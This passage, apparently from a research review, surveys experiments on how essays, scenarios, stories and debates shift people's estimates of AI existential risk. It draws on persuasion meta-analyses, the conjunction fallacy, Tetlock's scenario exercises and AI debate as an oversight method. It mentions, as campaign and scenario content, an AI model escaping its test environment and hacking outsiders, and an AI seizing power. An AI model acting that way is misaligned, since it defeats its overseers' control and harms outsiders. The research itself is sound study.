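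The first poll presented the arguments with counterarguments but no replies to the counterarguments. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, from AI Impacts, lists the arguments and counterarguments. The "second species" argument, for example, is that humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, so an AI "species" with greater abilities would dominate humans. One listed objection is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. In this poll, 21 people lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Those who lowered it often said they found the argument fairly compelling.

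When the group removed the counterarguments, slightly more people raised their answers than lowered them. In the largest poll, 20 percent of people (about 100) went up, 15 percent (about 75) went down and 65 percent did not change. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. If everyone who changed their answer had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 100 to 75 would occur about 7 percent of the time. For the 21 to 7 split with counterarguments, the figure is about 1 percent. The fall with counterarguments is therefore harder to dismiss as chance than the rise without them, even though it comes from only 40 people. But the group compared separate polls and did not randomly assign people to the two versions, so something else may have differed between them.

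The pattern fits a much larger body of research on other subjects. In 1999 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe published a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, that compared one-sided messages with two-sided ones, which mention opposing arguments. *Persuasive Success and Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports that two-sided messages were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages when they refuted the opposing arguments, with an average correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies. They were slightly less persuasive when they left those arguments unanswered, with an average of −0.05 across 65 studies. A correlation of 0.08 is roughly the difference between persuading 54 percent of one group and 46 percent of another.

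O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, pooled the two kinds and found almost no difference. Across all 107 studies, with 20,111 participants, the average correlation was −0.002. They calculated that the result of one further study would probably fall between −0.277 and 0.273. They found similar results for most of the 30 choices of form they examined, including whether to tell a story. The median advantage of the better option was about 0.10, and for 28 of the choices the probable range for a new study included both losses and gains.

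One of those choices, whether to state the conclusion, is close to the difference between an essay and a map. Across 17 studies, messages that stated their conclusion were on average more persuasive than parallel messages that omitted it, with a mean correlation of 0.10. A map should therefore be slightly less persuasive than an essay made from the same material, though the range of effects likely in a new study again includes zero.

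A writer who wants to inform readers still has reason to include the objections, because someone who lowers their estimate of the risk after reading an argument and a good objection to it may be reasoning well. A commenter on the AI Impacts poll found the reversal "embarrassing (as a human)" and suggested putting a reply under each counterargument. Judging by O'Keefe's results, replies would probably make the arguments more persuasive again. But they would also give one side the last word every time, making the list something like a persuasive essay again.

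The poll included a control argument, whose only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. It was third worst at raising probabilities but third best in the ratings of how compelling it was. One respondent rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their probability from 26 percent to zero. The rankings are rough, because 500 people were split among eleven arguments, with only about 45 readers for each. Even so, it's hard to trust the ratings much when an irrelevant argument ranked above most of the relevant ones.

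The probabilities people gave were also unstable, and the choice of buttons or a slider seems to have affected them more than most of the arguments did. Answers moved more in both directions when people used a slider, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Starting figures were substantially lower when people chose from buttons, perhaps because buttons for "<1%" and "1-5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

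### Before and after a talk

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk (approximately) at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. The event was therefore more like a message that raises and refutes objections than a one-sided essay. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analyses the answers of 89 people, out of about 180 present, who took the same short survey before and after.

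For the main question, people estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies can develop it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and the analysis used the midpoints. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, a move of just one range, and 61 percent of people didn't change their answer. The size of the shift depended on how much people said they already knew about the subject. The table omits one person who had heard nothing about it.

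| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Stayed | Went down | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Confidence followed a similar pattern, rising from an average of 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. People who had known only a little gained the most, 0.80, and those with more prior familiarity tended to gain less. People who raised their probability of catastrophe also tended to become more confident in their answer.

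Bayes' rule predicts smaller shifts among well-informed people, because they had already heard most of the arguments and taken them into account. Stubbornness would produce the same pattern, and the survey can't distinguish the two. The groups arrived with similar estimates, but the event seems to have created a disagreement, with the people who knew less giving higher figures afterwards. If the groups started level, the average shifts imply a gap of about 16 points between relative newcomers and self-described experts. That figure is unreliable because there were only ten experts, and only two of them changed their estimates.

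Kestin and Soares had no control group, such as a similar audience that heard a different speaker or no speaker, so they can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments. Twenty-nine people went up and six went down, which is too uneven to be just noise from answering twice. But some of the change could have come from social pressure, which they acknowledge is possible even with anonymous answers. Their audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll.

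Soares was the speaker and co-wrote the paper with the event's moderator. Their involvement matters less for the numbers than for their interpretation, since the questions were short and the paper gives the main counts. For example, they took the rise in confidence to suggest "a sense of greater clarity".

Other before-and-after surveys have weaker designs. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys by Alexia Georgiadis, who showed each group of 50 Americans or Dutch people a news article or video about AI risk. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Georgiadis had no control group either, and she classed any rise in an estimate as an effect and any fall as no effect. That rule would class the 20 percent of AI Impacts respondents whose estimates rose as affected, and the 15 percent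 whose estimates fell as unaffected.

In a pilot by Noah Wilson, 79 percent of people said they had become more concerned after spending an average of three minutes with educational material. Asking people whether they changed their minds is less reliable than asking the same question before and after, because it suggests the answer the researcher hopes for.

### AI researchers

If prior knowledge makes people harder to persuade, AI researchers should be harder still. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he emailed. He randomly assigned each expert one of four short readings. One was an excerpt by Stuart Russell, author of a leading AI textbook, and another was Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies. The third came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as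 a vivid scenario of the near future. The fourth, a WIRED news story that did not discuss existential risk, served as the baseline. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

The respondents became very slightly more concerned, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Russell's excerpt was the best received. One respondent complained that a reading had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Field thinks this resistance supports the idea that experts hold one of two settled worldviews, in which AI is either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. The answers do cluster that way, so the worldviews may well be real. But only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, and an effect the size of Alexander's would almost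 certainly go undetected in groups that small.

Field also found that experts who knew less about AI safety research were less worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature, in which case a good essay might reduce it. The causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The random assignment could have helped settle this, but there were too few readers.

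Conversation may persuade people more than reading does. Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, putting the standard arguments to them and asking what they thought. According to *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews*, 51 percent said five or six months later that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 82 of the 86 people Gates contacted for the follow-up replied. Interviewees can raise their own objections and get answers, and Mercier and Sperber think people reason best in this kind of exchange. But the effects are self-reported, and there was no comparison group. Of the 58 people asked whether they had changed their minds during the interview, 24 said they had. That proportion is probably too high, because Gates tended not to ask people who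 seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds.

### Headlines and campaign messages

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest experiments, which also used the shortest texts, and reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The three online experiments took place in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. A control group saw no headlines, and each of the other groups saw five, with brief lead texts, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

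Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the last. On a ten-point version of the question, ratings rose by 0.31 points, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi realized after the first experiment that answers to the capability question might reflect both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, so they added separate questions about each.

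The experiments mainly tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. They found no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction. The third, larger experiment showed no such drop. Throughout, people worried more about immediate harms than existential ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these results weigh against distraction in individual readers but leave open whether existential risk crowds out other subjects when institutions set agendas and distribute funding.

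*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. This method only compares the messages with one another, so the weakest might still persuade people who read it on its own, and the strongest might not change what anyone believes.

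Trippenbach and colleagues, one of whom works at CFG, also think that people dismiss *AI 2027* because they have a poor intuition for exponential growth, which makes the scenario feel unrealistic. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence of such psychological effects in the case of AI.

A more recent test suggests that campaigners can raise both near and distant dangers. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. A message in favour of safety guardrails appealed to all four groups when it began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described an AI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked outsiders, and then turned to future catastrophes. The finding can help campaigners who want political support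 decide the order in which to present dangers, but it doesn't show how probable those dangers are.

### Persuasion and calibration

If someone at the Harvard talk moved exactly as the average did, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, whether they became more accurate depends on q, the probability best supported by the evidence. When a person states a probability p, the avoidable part of their expected Brier score, a measure of error, is (p − q)². If q is 90 percent, the shift lowers this part from 0.156 to 0.110. If q is 5 percent, the median answer AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, the shift raises it from 0.207 to 0.269. The shift improves accuracy if q is above 53.7 percent, halfway between 50.5 and 56.9, and reduces it if q is lower.

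The survey cannot show which of these is the case. Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times as probable if people tended to move upward as they would be if up and down were equally likely. That is strong evidence that the audience moved, but not about how dangerous AI is.

Treating every rise as a success also assumes that everyone starts too low. In the AI Impacts poll, the average starting probability was 24 percent and the median was 11 percent, so starting estimates varied widely and can't all have been too low by the same amount. A text that improved calibration would probably raise some readers' estimates and lower others', and the average might hardly change.

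In the AI Impacts poll, the argument that experts put substantial credence, "e.g. 5%", on human extinction from AI was the worst of all the arguments at raising people's probabilities. A commenter suggested that people who had started with a much higher figure were moving towards 5 percent. If they had good reason to trust the experts, that was the right response, and the argument may have been one of the best in the poll for calibration despite being the least persuasive.

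A rise in confidence is just as hard to interpret. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never seen it might both put the chance of heads at 50 percent, but the first should be surer of that figure. So it can be reasonable to become more confident without changing one's estimate. But at Harvard, confidence rose most among people who had known little about the subject and had just spent an hour listening mainly to one advocate. The top of the scale was labelled "Completely confident (firm, unchangeable view)", which is not a good state of mind on a question this uncertain. Kestin and Soares see the link between rising probabilities and rising confidence as evidence that people had really updated their beliefs. That is probably right, but a skilled speaker with a false thesis could produce the same result.

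Researchers can treat persuasion as an improvement when they already know the correct answer. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI system that tried to talk them out of it. When researchers warned participants that the AI would try to persuade them, their belief still fell by about 9 points, which was not detectably different from the drop in the standard version. Making the AI's replies about half as long didn't detectably weaken the effect either. The only change that did was telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument.

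This suggests that readers respond to facts and not just to eloquence, which is encouraging for essayists who have good evidence. It is less reassuring about AI risk, because many of the important claims are about the future and nobody can look them up.

To measure calibration, researchers could randomly assign people to read an essay, a map or an unrelated text, then ask them for probabilities on dozens of questions about AI that will resolve within a year or two. Some questions should be ones to which a credulous reader of the essay would assign too high a probability. The researchers could score the answers as the questions resolved. To find out whether people understood their disagreements better, they could also ask for the probability of each main step in the argument, which would show where two people like Ana and Ben disagree. Alexander came closest to this in 2016 by asking about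 the separate steps. But he collected ratings from 1 to 10, which can't be multiplied together to check whether a reader's view of the conclusion follows from their view of the steps.

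## Experiments on imagining and narrating futures

People who read an argument about AI risk seldom changed their estimates by much. A story might change them more, because it lets readers follow events as they unfold instead of weighing the reasons to expect them. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how imagining, explaining or reading about a particular future affects people's probability estimates. Their results are mainly relevant to single scenarios and sets of scenarios. Few of the experiments concerned AI, and many used only a sentence or a paragraph, so judging how far the results apply to a text as long as *AI 2027* is partly guesswork.

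### Running the future in the head

*The Simulation Heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1981) suggests that people estimate probabilities they can't look up by running a rough model of the world in their heads. Asked for the chance that American forces will intervene within ten years to secure the oilfields of Saudi Arabia, they start from something like the present, look for a path to that outcome, and judge it more probable the more easily they find one. A writer who supplies a path spares the reader the search, so the outcome should then seem more likely.

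Kahneman and Tversky had only early evidence about how this mental model works, drawn from how people imagine undoing the past. About 60 students read that a Mr Jones took an unusual route home and died when a drugged teenager drove a truck into his car. Another 60 or so read that he took his regular route but left work early. Both groups then completed the sentence "If only..." on behalf of his family. Of the students who read that the route was unusual, 33 changed it, compared with only 8 of those who read that it was normal. Students tended to change whatever was unusual back to normal. None suggested that Jones might have reached the junction two or three seconds sooner, though that would also have saved him.

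From this they inferred that a scenario is convincing when each step follows naturally from the one before, without strange coincidences. Their informal impression was that plausibility depends much more on a story's weakest step than on the number of steps. Plausibility judged this way would be a poor guide to probability. A story with ten steps at 90 percent each is less probable than a story with only one uncertain step, at 50 percent, but it should feel likelier because its weakest step is stronger.

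They also offered two hypotheses about the errors this would cause. The first was that people would overrate futures that turn on dramatic events and underrate those that come from slow, incremental change. If so, readers will overestimate the chance that an AI system seizes power one particular summer and underestimate the chance that humans gradually lose influence. The second was that people would overrate outcomes with one plausible path relative to outcomes that could happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. Kahneman and Tversky thought this would make planners too optimistic, since a plan is a chain of plausible steps that many different surprises could break. The same bias would make both stories of disaster and stories of how the world stays safe, such as *AI 2040*, seem more likely than they are.

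Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event is enough to make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he had 97 undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made students more likely to predict that the team would reach a major bowl game, but had no such effect on their predictions of its record. Some students in both experiments also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, but this made no difference to their predictions. Carroll concluded that an imagined event seems more probable simply because it has become easier to picture.

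Derek Koehler reviewed many experiments of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and gave a different account. To explain or imagine an outcome, people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits what they know. This leads them to see the whole problem in terms of that outcome, which affects how they judge evidence and what further information they look for. As a result, the alternatives seem less likely. If Koehler is right, an essay should have some of the same effect as a story, because following an argument usually means temporarily supposing its thesis is true.

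His account also suggests a remedy in making people take a rival outcome equally seriously. Craig Anderson had already tried this in a 1982 experiment, which *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes. Participants studied data on whether firefighters who like taking risks do their jobs better or worse, and some wrote an explanation of the relationship. Anderson then told them that the data were fictitious. People who had written an explanation still believed in the relationship more strongly than people who had not. Writing a second explanation, for the opposite relationship, significantly reduced this bias, but people still leaned towards the relationship they had explained first. Describing both possible relationships before seeing any data worked equally well.

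Later experiments by Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found that the second explanation needn't be the opposite of the first, provided that it is plausible. This is an argument for reading at least two AI scenarios, preferably with different steps. The two endings of *AI 2027* probably don't serve this purpose well. They share a history until late in the story, so neither offers an alternative to the rapid progress before the branch.

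### The invasion of Poland

Carroll's students could not contradict themselves, since any probability of a Carter victory is logically possible. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) used questions where adding detail can never justify a higher probability. The best known is about a woman called Linda, but another is closer to scenario writing. They put it to 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations.

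The forecasters' average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. The longer story can't be more probable, yet the forecasters rated it more than three times as probable. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. Among 245 students, the average estimate was 2.2 percent for a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and 3.1 percent for a Californian earthquake that would cause such a flood.

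A causal link between two events seems to be a large part of why people judge both together more likely than one alone. In another problem, 58 percent of students thought a randomly chosen man more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about one man's heart attack and a second, unrelated man's age, the proportion fell to 29 percent. In problems about crimes, they found that adding a motive raises the judged probability most when the motive explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have come to mind unprompted. A good plot twist in an AI scenario has all three qualities.

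The forecasters' result allows a kinder interpretation. Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one of the two questions. Those asked only about the suspension may not have thought of Poland, which was then under martial law, while the others were told of a route to suspension they might have overlooked. Each group could have answered sensibly given what it had in mind. The two groups' answers are inconsistent, but the experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth, and the lower estimate could have been the worse one. The kinder interpretation doesn't work for the heart-attack problem, in which each person compared the two statements directly.

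Wording makes a large difference to how often people commit the conjunction fallacy. When students estimated what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65 percent of them gave the second a higher figure. Only 25 percent did so when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. The error rate fell to 11 percent when students first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that using frequencies can make this fallacy and several other biases disappear. *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, by Collins, reviews the dispute. The error did not disappear in this case, but the improvement was big for so little effort. A scenario's author could borrow the method by asking readers to picture 100 futures consistent with present knowledge and say how many contain each step.

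Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set bounds on its probability. But they warned against using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities, calling this "highly misleading".

### Unpacking

Listing the ways an event could happen can raise its probability in people's minds even if no single story is very convincing. In 1994 Tversky and Koehler explained this with support theory, which starts from the idea that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has some support, *s*, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

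s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People usually judge an event to be more likely when its description names its components instead of using a general term. Replacing the general term with the components is called unpacking. In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, Stanford students estimated a 58 percent chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73 percent.

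Suppose that for one reader, "AI catastrophe" has a support of 2 and "no AI catastrophe" has 8, which gives catastrophe a probability of 20 percent. An essayist then describes three routes to catastrophe, each with a support of 1.5. Catastrophe now has a total support of 4.5, so its probability rises to 4.5/12.5, or 36 percent. If the essayist also describes several ways to avoid catastrophe, raising the support for "no AI catastrophe" to 12, the probability falls to 4.5/16.5, or 27 percent. On this theory, Nate Soares's advice to spell out what survival requires is reasonable, but so is spelling out how humanity might survive without those things.

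Unpacking sometimes corrects an oversight. If a reader had forgotten about deliberate misuse of AI, 36 percent may be a better estimate than 20. The theory predicts which way the estimate will move, but whether it becomes more accurate depends on what the reader had overlooked.

Leaving possibilities out makes them seem less likely. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. Those who saw the full diagram put about 8 percent of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw a diagram without several major branches, which should have raised that category to about 47 percent, but they put it at only 14 percent. They had assigned most of the missing causes' probability to the causes still shown. Readers of a set of scenarios could easily make the same mistake, because futures that nobody wrote up have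 no names or plots to bring them to mind.

When people judge three or more futures separately, they compare each one with a vague "everything else", and their probabilities can add up to well over 100 percent. With only two descriptions, the formula always gives probabilities that add up to 100 percent.

### Tetlock's experts on Canada and Japan

Philip Tetlock found the same thing when he put political experts through scenario exercises, as he reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He divides experts mainly into foxes, who draw on many ideas and criticize their own, and hedgehogs, who fit events into one big theory. Foxes are usually better forecasters. When events proved them wrong, foxes changed their minds by 59 percent of the amount Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by 19 percent, according to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book. Scenario consultants promise to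 cure overconfidence, so one would expect their methods to make hedgehogs forecast more like foxes.

The participants included specialists and professionals judging matters outside their own field, whom Tetlock called dilettantes. They imagined increasingly specific futures for Canada, including its disintegration, and for the Japanese economy. For instance, Quebec might secede, after which the isolated Maritime provinces would keep close ties with Ontario while Alberta explored closer ties with the United States.

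Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 percent. Afterwards, every outcome seemed likelier to them, and the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent, as the economist Bryan Caplan recounts in Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*. LeCompte adds that the inflation was greater for futures in which something changed than for the status quo, and that more detail increased it. It was also greater for experts than for dilettantes, and for foxes than for hedgehogs. Foxes working on their own specialty, who would normally be among the best people to ask, inflated their probabilities the most.

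The likely reason is that they knew enough to fill out each story and were inclined to take it seriously. Hedgehogs immediately rejected most of the stories, which is a bad habit in general but protected them here. Many people who read long AI scenarios for pleasure are probably knowledgeable and pride themselves on being open-minded, so this evidence suggests they have more reason than most to check that their probabilities add up.

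Hedgehogs and foxes also corrected themselves differently once Tetlock pointed out the problem. Suppose an expert started with 10 percent for the breakup of Canada, 20 percent for a looser federation and 70 percent for no change, and after the exercise gave 40, 45 and 73 percent, which add up to 158. Hedgehogs tended to go back to their original figures, which here would mean 10 percent for a breakup. Foxes tended to keep the proportions they had reached during the exercise, and shrinking all three figures to fit gives 25 percent for a breakup. The foxes' method makes the figures add up to 100 percent but keeps most of the effect of the stories. Someone who notices that their probabilities for five AI scenarios add up to 150 percent, and divides each by 1.5, is using the same method.

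It is harder to say whether the exercises made the experts less accurate. They raised the probabilities of events that did not happen, which Caplan counts as a loss of accuracy. LeCompte calls the evidence limited, and it comes from only two countries. Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point in 1995, so it was not unreasonable for an expert to take a breakup more seriously. The incoherence is much better established than the loss of accuracy, because probabilities that add up to 158 percent are wrong regardless of what happened in Canada.

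Tetlock found that experts tend to remember their forecasts as better than they were. Exercises about the conditions that had existed at the time partly corrected these memories. But when the experts imagined alternative histories, the probabilities they assigned again added up to well over 100 percent.

Intelligence agencies have a similar problem with the probabilities their analysts give. In an experiment published in 2018, analysts were vulnerable to unpacking whether or not they used a well-known procedure for comparing competing hypotheses, and the procedure did not make them more accurate. But the mean error fell by 61 percent when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaged them across analysts.

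### Wider ranges and better decisions

Scenario planners have their own experiments, though Litchfield and Fan describe rigorous ones as scarce. Most measure something other than the probability of a named event, such as the range that a forecaster is 90 percent sure will contain next year's oil price. People's ranges are typically far too narrow, so the true value falls outside them much more than a tenth of the time. Widening them usually improves calibration.

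Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that working with several scenarios could widen the ranges people gave in their estimates. He argued that this set one bias against another, because the vividness that produces conjunction errors also makes people take extreme outcomes seriously. His explanation largely reconciles his result with Tetlock's. If high and low oil prices both come to seem more likely, a person who gives a range will widen it, while a person who gives separate probabilities for high, medium and low prices may end up with a total above 100 percent. The same scenarios can therefore reduce a reader's overconfidence about a quantity, such as the year in which AGI arrives, and distort that reader's probabilities for a list of outcomes.

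People also don't necessarily feel less sure when their ranges widen. Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek (1996) gave people scenarios to read instead of asking them to write any, and measured range and confidence separately. Conflicting scenarios led to wider ranges, but reading scenarios tended to increase people's confidence in their forecasts, possibly because they felt they now understood the subject. If a study of AI scenarios recorded only readers' confidence, researchers might therefore miss a real improvement in the ranges readers gave, or mistake a feeling of understanding for a better forecast.

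Other researchers have studied how scenarios affect decisions. In an experiment with graduate management students, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning made choices less sensitive to how a problem was framed and improved their quality. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) found that using several scenarios did not, on average, make field experts less confident when judging long-range investments. The experts judged an investment more or less favourably depending on how useful it would be in the scenario they had just considered, and after considering several scenarios they leaned towards flexible options.

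Experts can sensibly prefer flexibility even if their probability estimates have not improved. An official who has read five AI scenarios might reasonably fund something that would be useful in four of them, even with no idea which scenario is most likely. This is the strongest argument for a scenario set like CFG's, which deliberately omits probabilities. However, better decisions of this kind give no reason to think the official's forecasts are now better calibrated.

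The strongest evidence that scenario methods can improve probability estimates comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by the American intelligence community. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 1,600 people to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average different estimates and avoid common errors such as overconfidence.

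Over the first year, in which 85 questions closed, people with scenario training were significantly more accurate than people with none, and people with probability training were more accurate still, though the differences were modest. Among people who worked alone, average Brier scores for forecasts made in a question's first week were 0.44 with no training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. (These scores run from 0 (best) to 2, so they are twice what the usual formula for yes-or-no questions would give.) For forecasts made midway through the time a question was open, people working alone averaged 0.40 with either no training or scenario training, and 0.36 with probability training. Mellers and colleagues kept only the probability training for the second year.

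The scenario course also warned people against overpredicting change, writing incoherent scenarios and giving a complete set of outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. These were errors that Tetlock, a member of the team, had found among the experts he studied. Since the course taught the warnings and the scenario techniques together, the tournament can't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show that reading someone else's scenarios helps, because these forecasters learned to make their own and then answered dozens of questions whose outcomes they would soon learn.

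Having several possibilities in mind can also make people less curious. In two experiments, Litchfield and Fan gave participants the case of a fast-food manager who complains that all her employees steal, and asked some participants to write more than one explanation. Doing so made them more willing to delay acting while they looked for information, but it could also leave them feeling that they needed no more data because they already had several good explanations. A minister with five polished AI scenarios might also feel no need for more information.

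### Victims, fear and absorption

We learn little from the forecasting experiments about emotion, which is a large part of what a story adds to an argument. Tabi Ward led a study of emotional AI stories as an honours project, with 1,794 participants from the United States, Britain and Australia. Each person read one short story about a risk such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that used statistics to show the scale of the problem. The researchers drafted the stories with ChatGPT and edited them to match in length and tone.

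Concern about AI risks rose after every story, but significantly more after those with an identifiable victim. Participants also rated the victim stories as more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that vividness accounted for the larger increase in concern. The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by an AI system. It was the only hypothetical story, since the others resembled real news reports.

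Neither version argued for a thesis, so the experiment compared two ways of presenting a danger, not a scenario with an essay. Like Alexander's experiment, it measured concern, not probability. Unlike a single victim, a statistic can be evidence that a danger is common, so if the statistics were accurate, readers of the less moving version had better information about the scale of the problem. The advantage of describing victims may also be hard to use in writing about extinction, because extinction would kill everyone and has not happened yet.

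Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, worry that frightening AI scenarios lead people, including security planners, to neglect probability and treat whatever is possible as likely. As a precedent, they cite Nancy Kanwisher's observation that 90 percent of the nuclear war scenarios in 1960 at the RAND Corporation, a defence think tank, assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which was very unlikely. Planning for such an attack encouraged the United States to keep weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental war more likely.

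They still recommend that planners use scenarios, because they think it is better to imagine unfamiliar threats on purpose than to let familiar ones shape people's expectations unnoticed. They advise using several scenarios, avoiding exotic or emotionally charged ones, and rewriting the future as little as possible. The last part has aged badly. They counted predictions that depend on machine-learning methods or datasets that do not yet exist as breaking this rule, and in 2020 that would have excluded a good deal of what AI has since done.

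Stories can also make readers less inclined to look for faults. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) studied transportation, their term for being absorbed in a narrative, with attention, feelings and mental imagery all focused on it. In one of their stories, a psychiatric patient kills a little girl in a shopping mall. Readers who were more transported held beliefs closer to the story's afterwards and found fewer false notes in it. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference.

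Much of this evidence is correlational, and people who already shared the story's outlook may have found it easier to become absorbed. If absorption does reduce fault-finding, that is a particular problem for readers of scenarios, who need to ask at each step how probable the next one is. The result for labels suggests that a reader absorbed in *AI 2027* might accept that it is only one possible future and still come away believing the story.

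No published trial appears to have randomly assigned readers to a scenario or an essay about the same AI risk. Field's survey of AI experts came closest, but the scenario and the argument he used differed in much more than form, and too few people read either. In a fair test, one author would present the same danger both ways, at the same length and with the same facts. Readers would then give separate probabilities for at least three mutually exclusive outcomes, such as catastrophe through misuse, catastrophe through loss of control, and neither. If the scenario raised all three probabilities, its readers would have repeated the mistake of Tetlock's experts, but in a survey only about catastrophe, the result would have looked like successful persuasion.

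## Experiments on debate before a judge

Experiments on debate use questions with known answers, so they can show both whether people changed their minds and whether they were right to. Experiments on essays and scenarios can usually show only whether readers changed their minds. In a debate experiment, a judge who lacks some of the relevant information hears from one or two better-informed advocates and then picks an answer. AI researchers run these experiments to find out whether people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two such systems argue in front of a human judge, hoping that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

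The experiments compare hearing one side with hearing both, so their results are relevant to thesis-driven essays and the replies to them. None gave judges a neutral map of the question.

### Judges who cannot see the text

The standard question is about a science-fiction story of roughly 5,000 words and has two possible answers, one correct and one tempting but wrong. Only the advocates can read the story, but they may quote short passages to the judge, which software certifies as genuine. In a debate, each advocate defends one answer. In the usual comparison, called consultancy, a single advocate defends the answer the researchers assign, which is wrong half the time. The judge doesn't know whether the consultant is right, but can usually ask questions.

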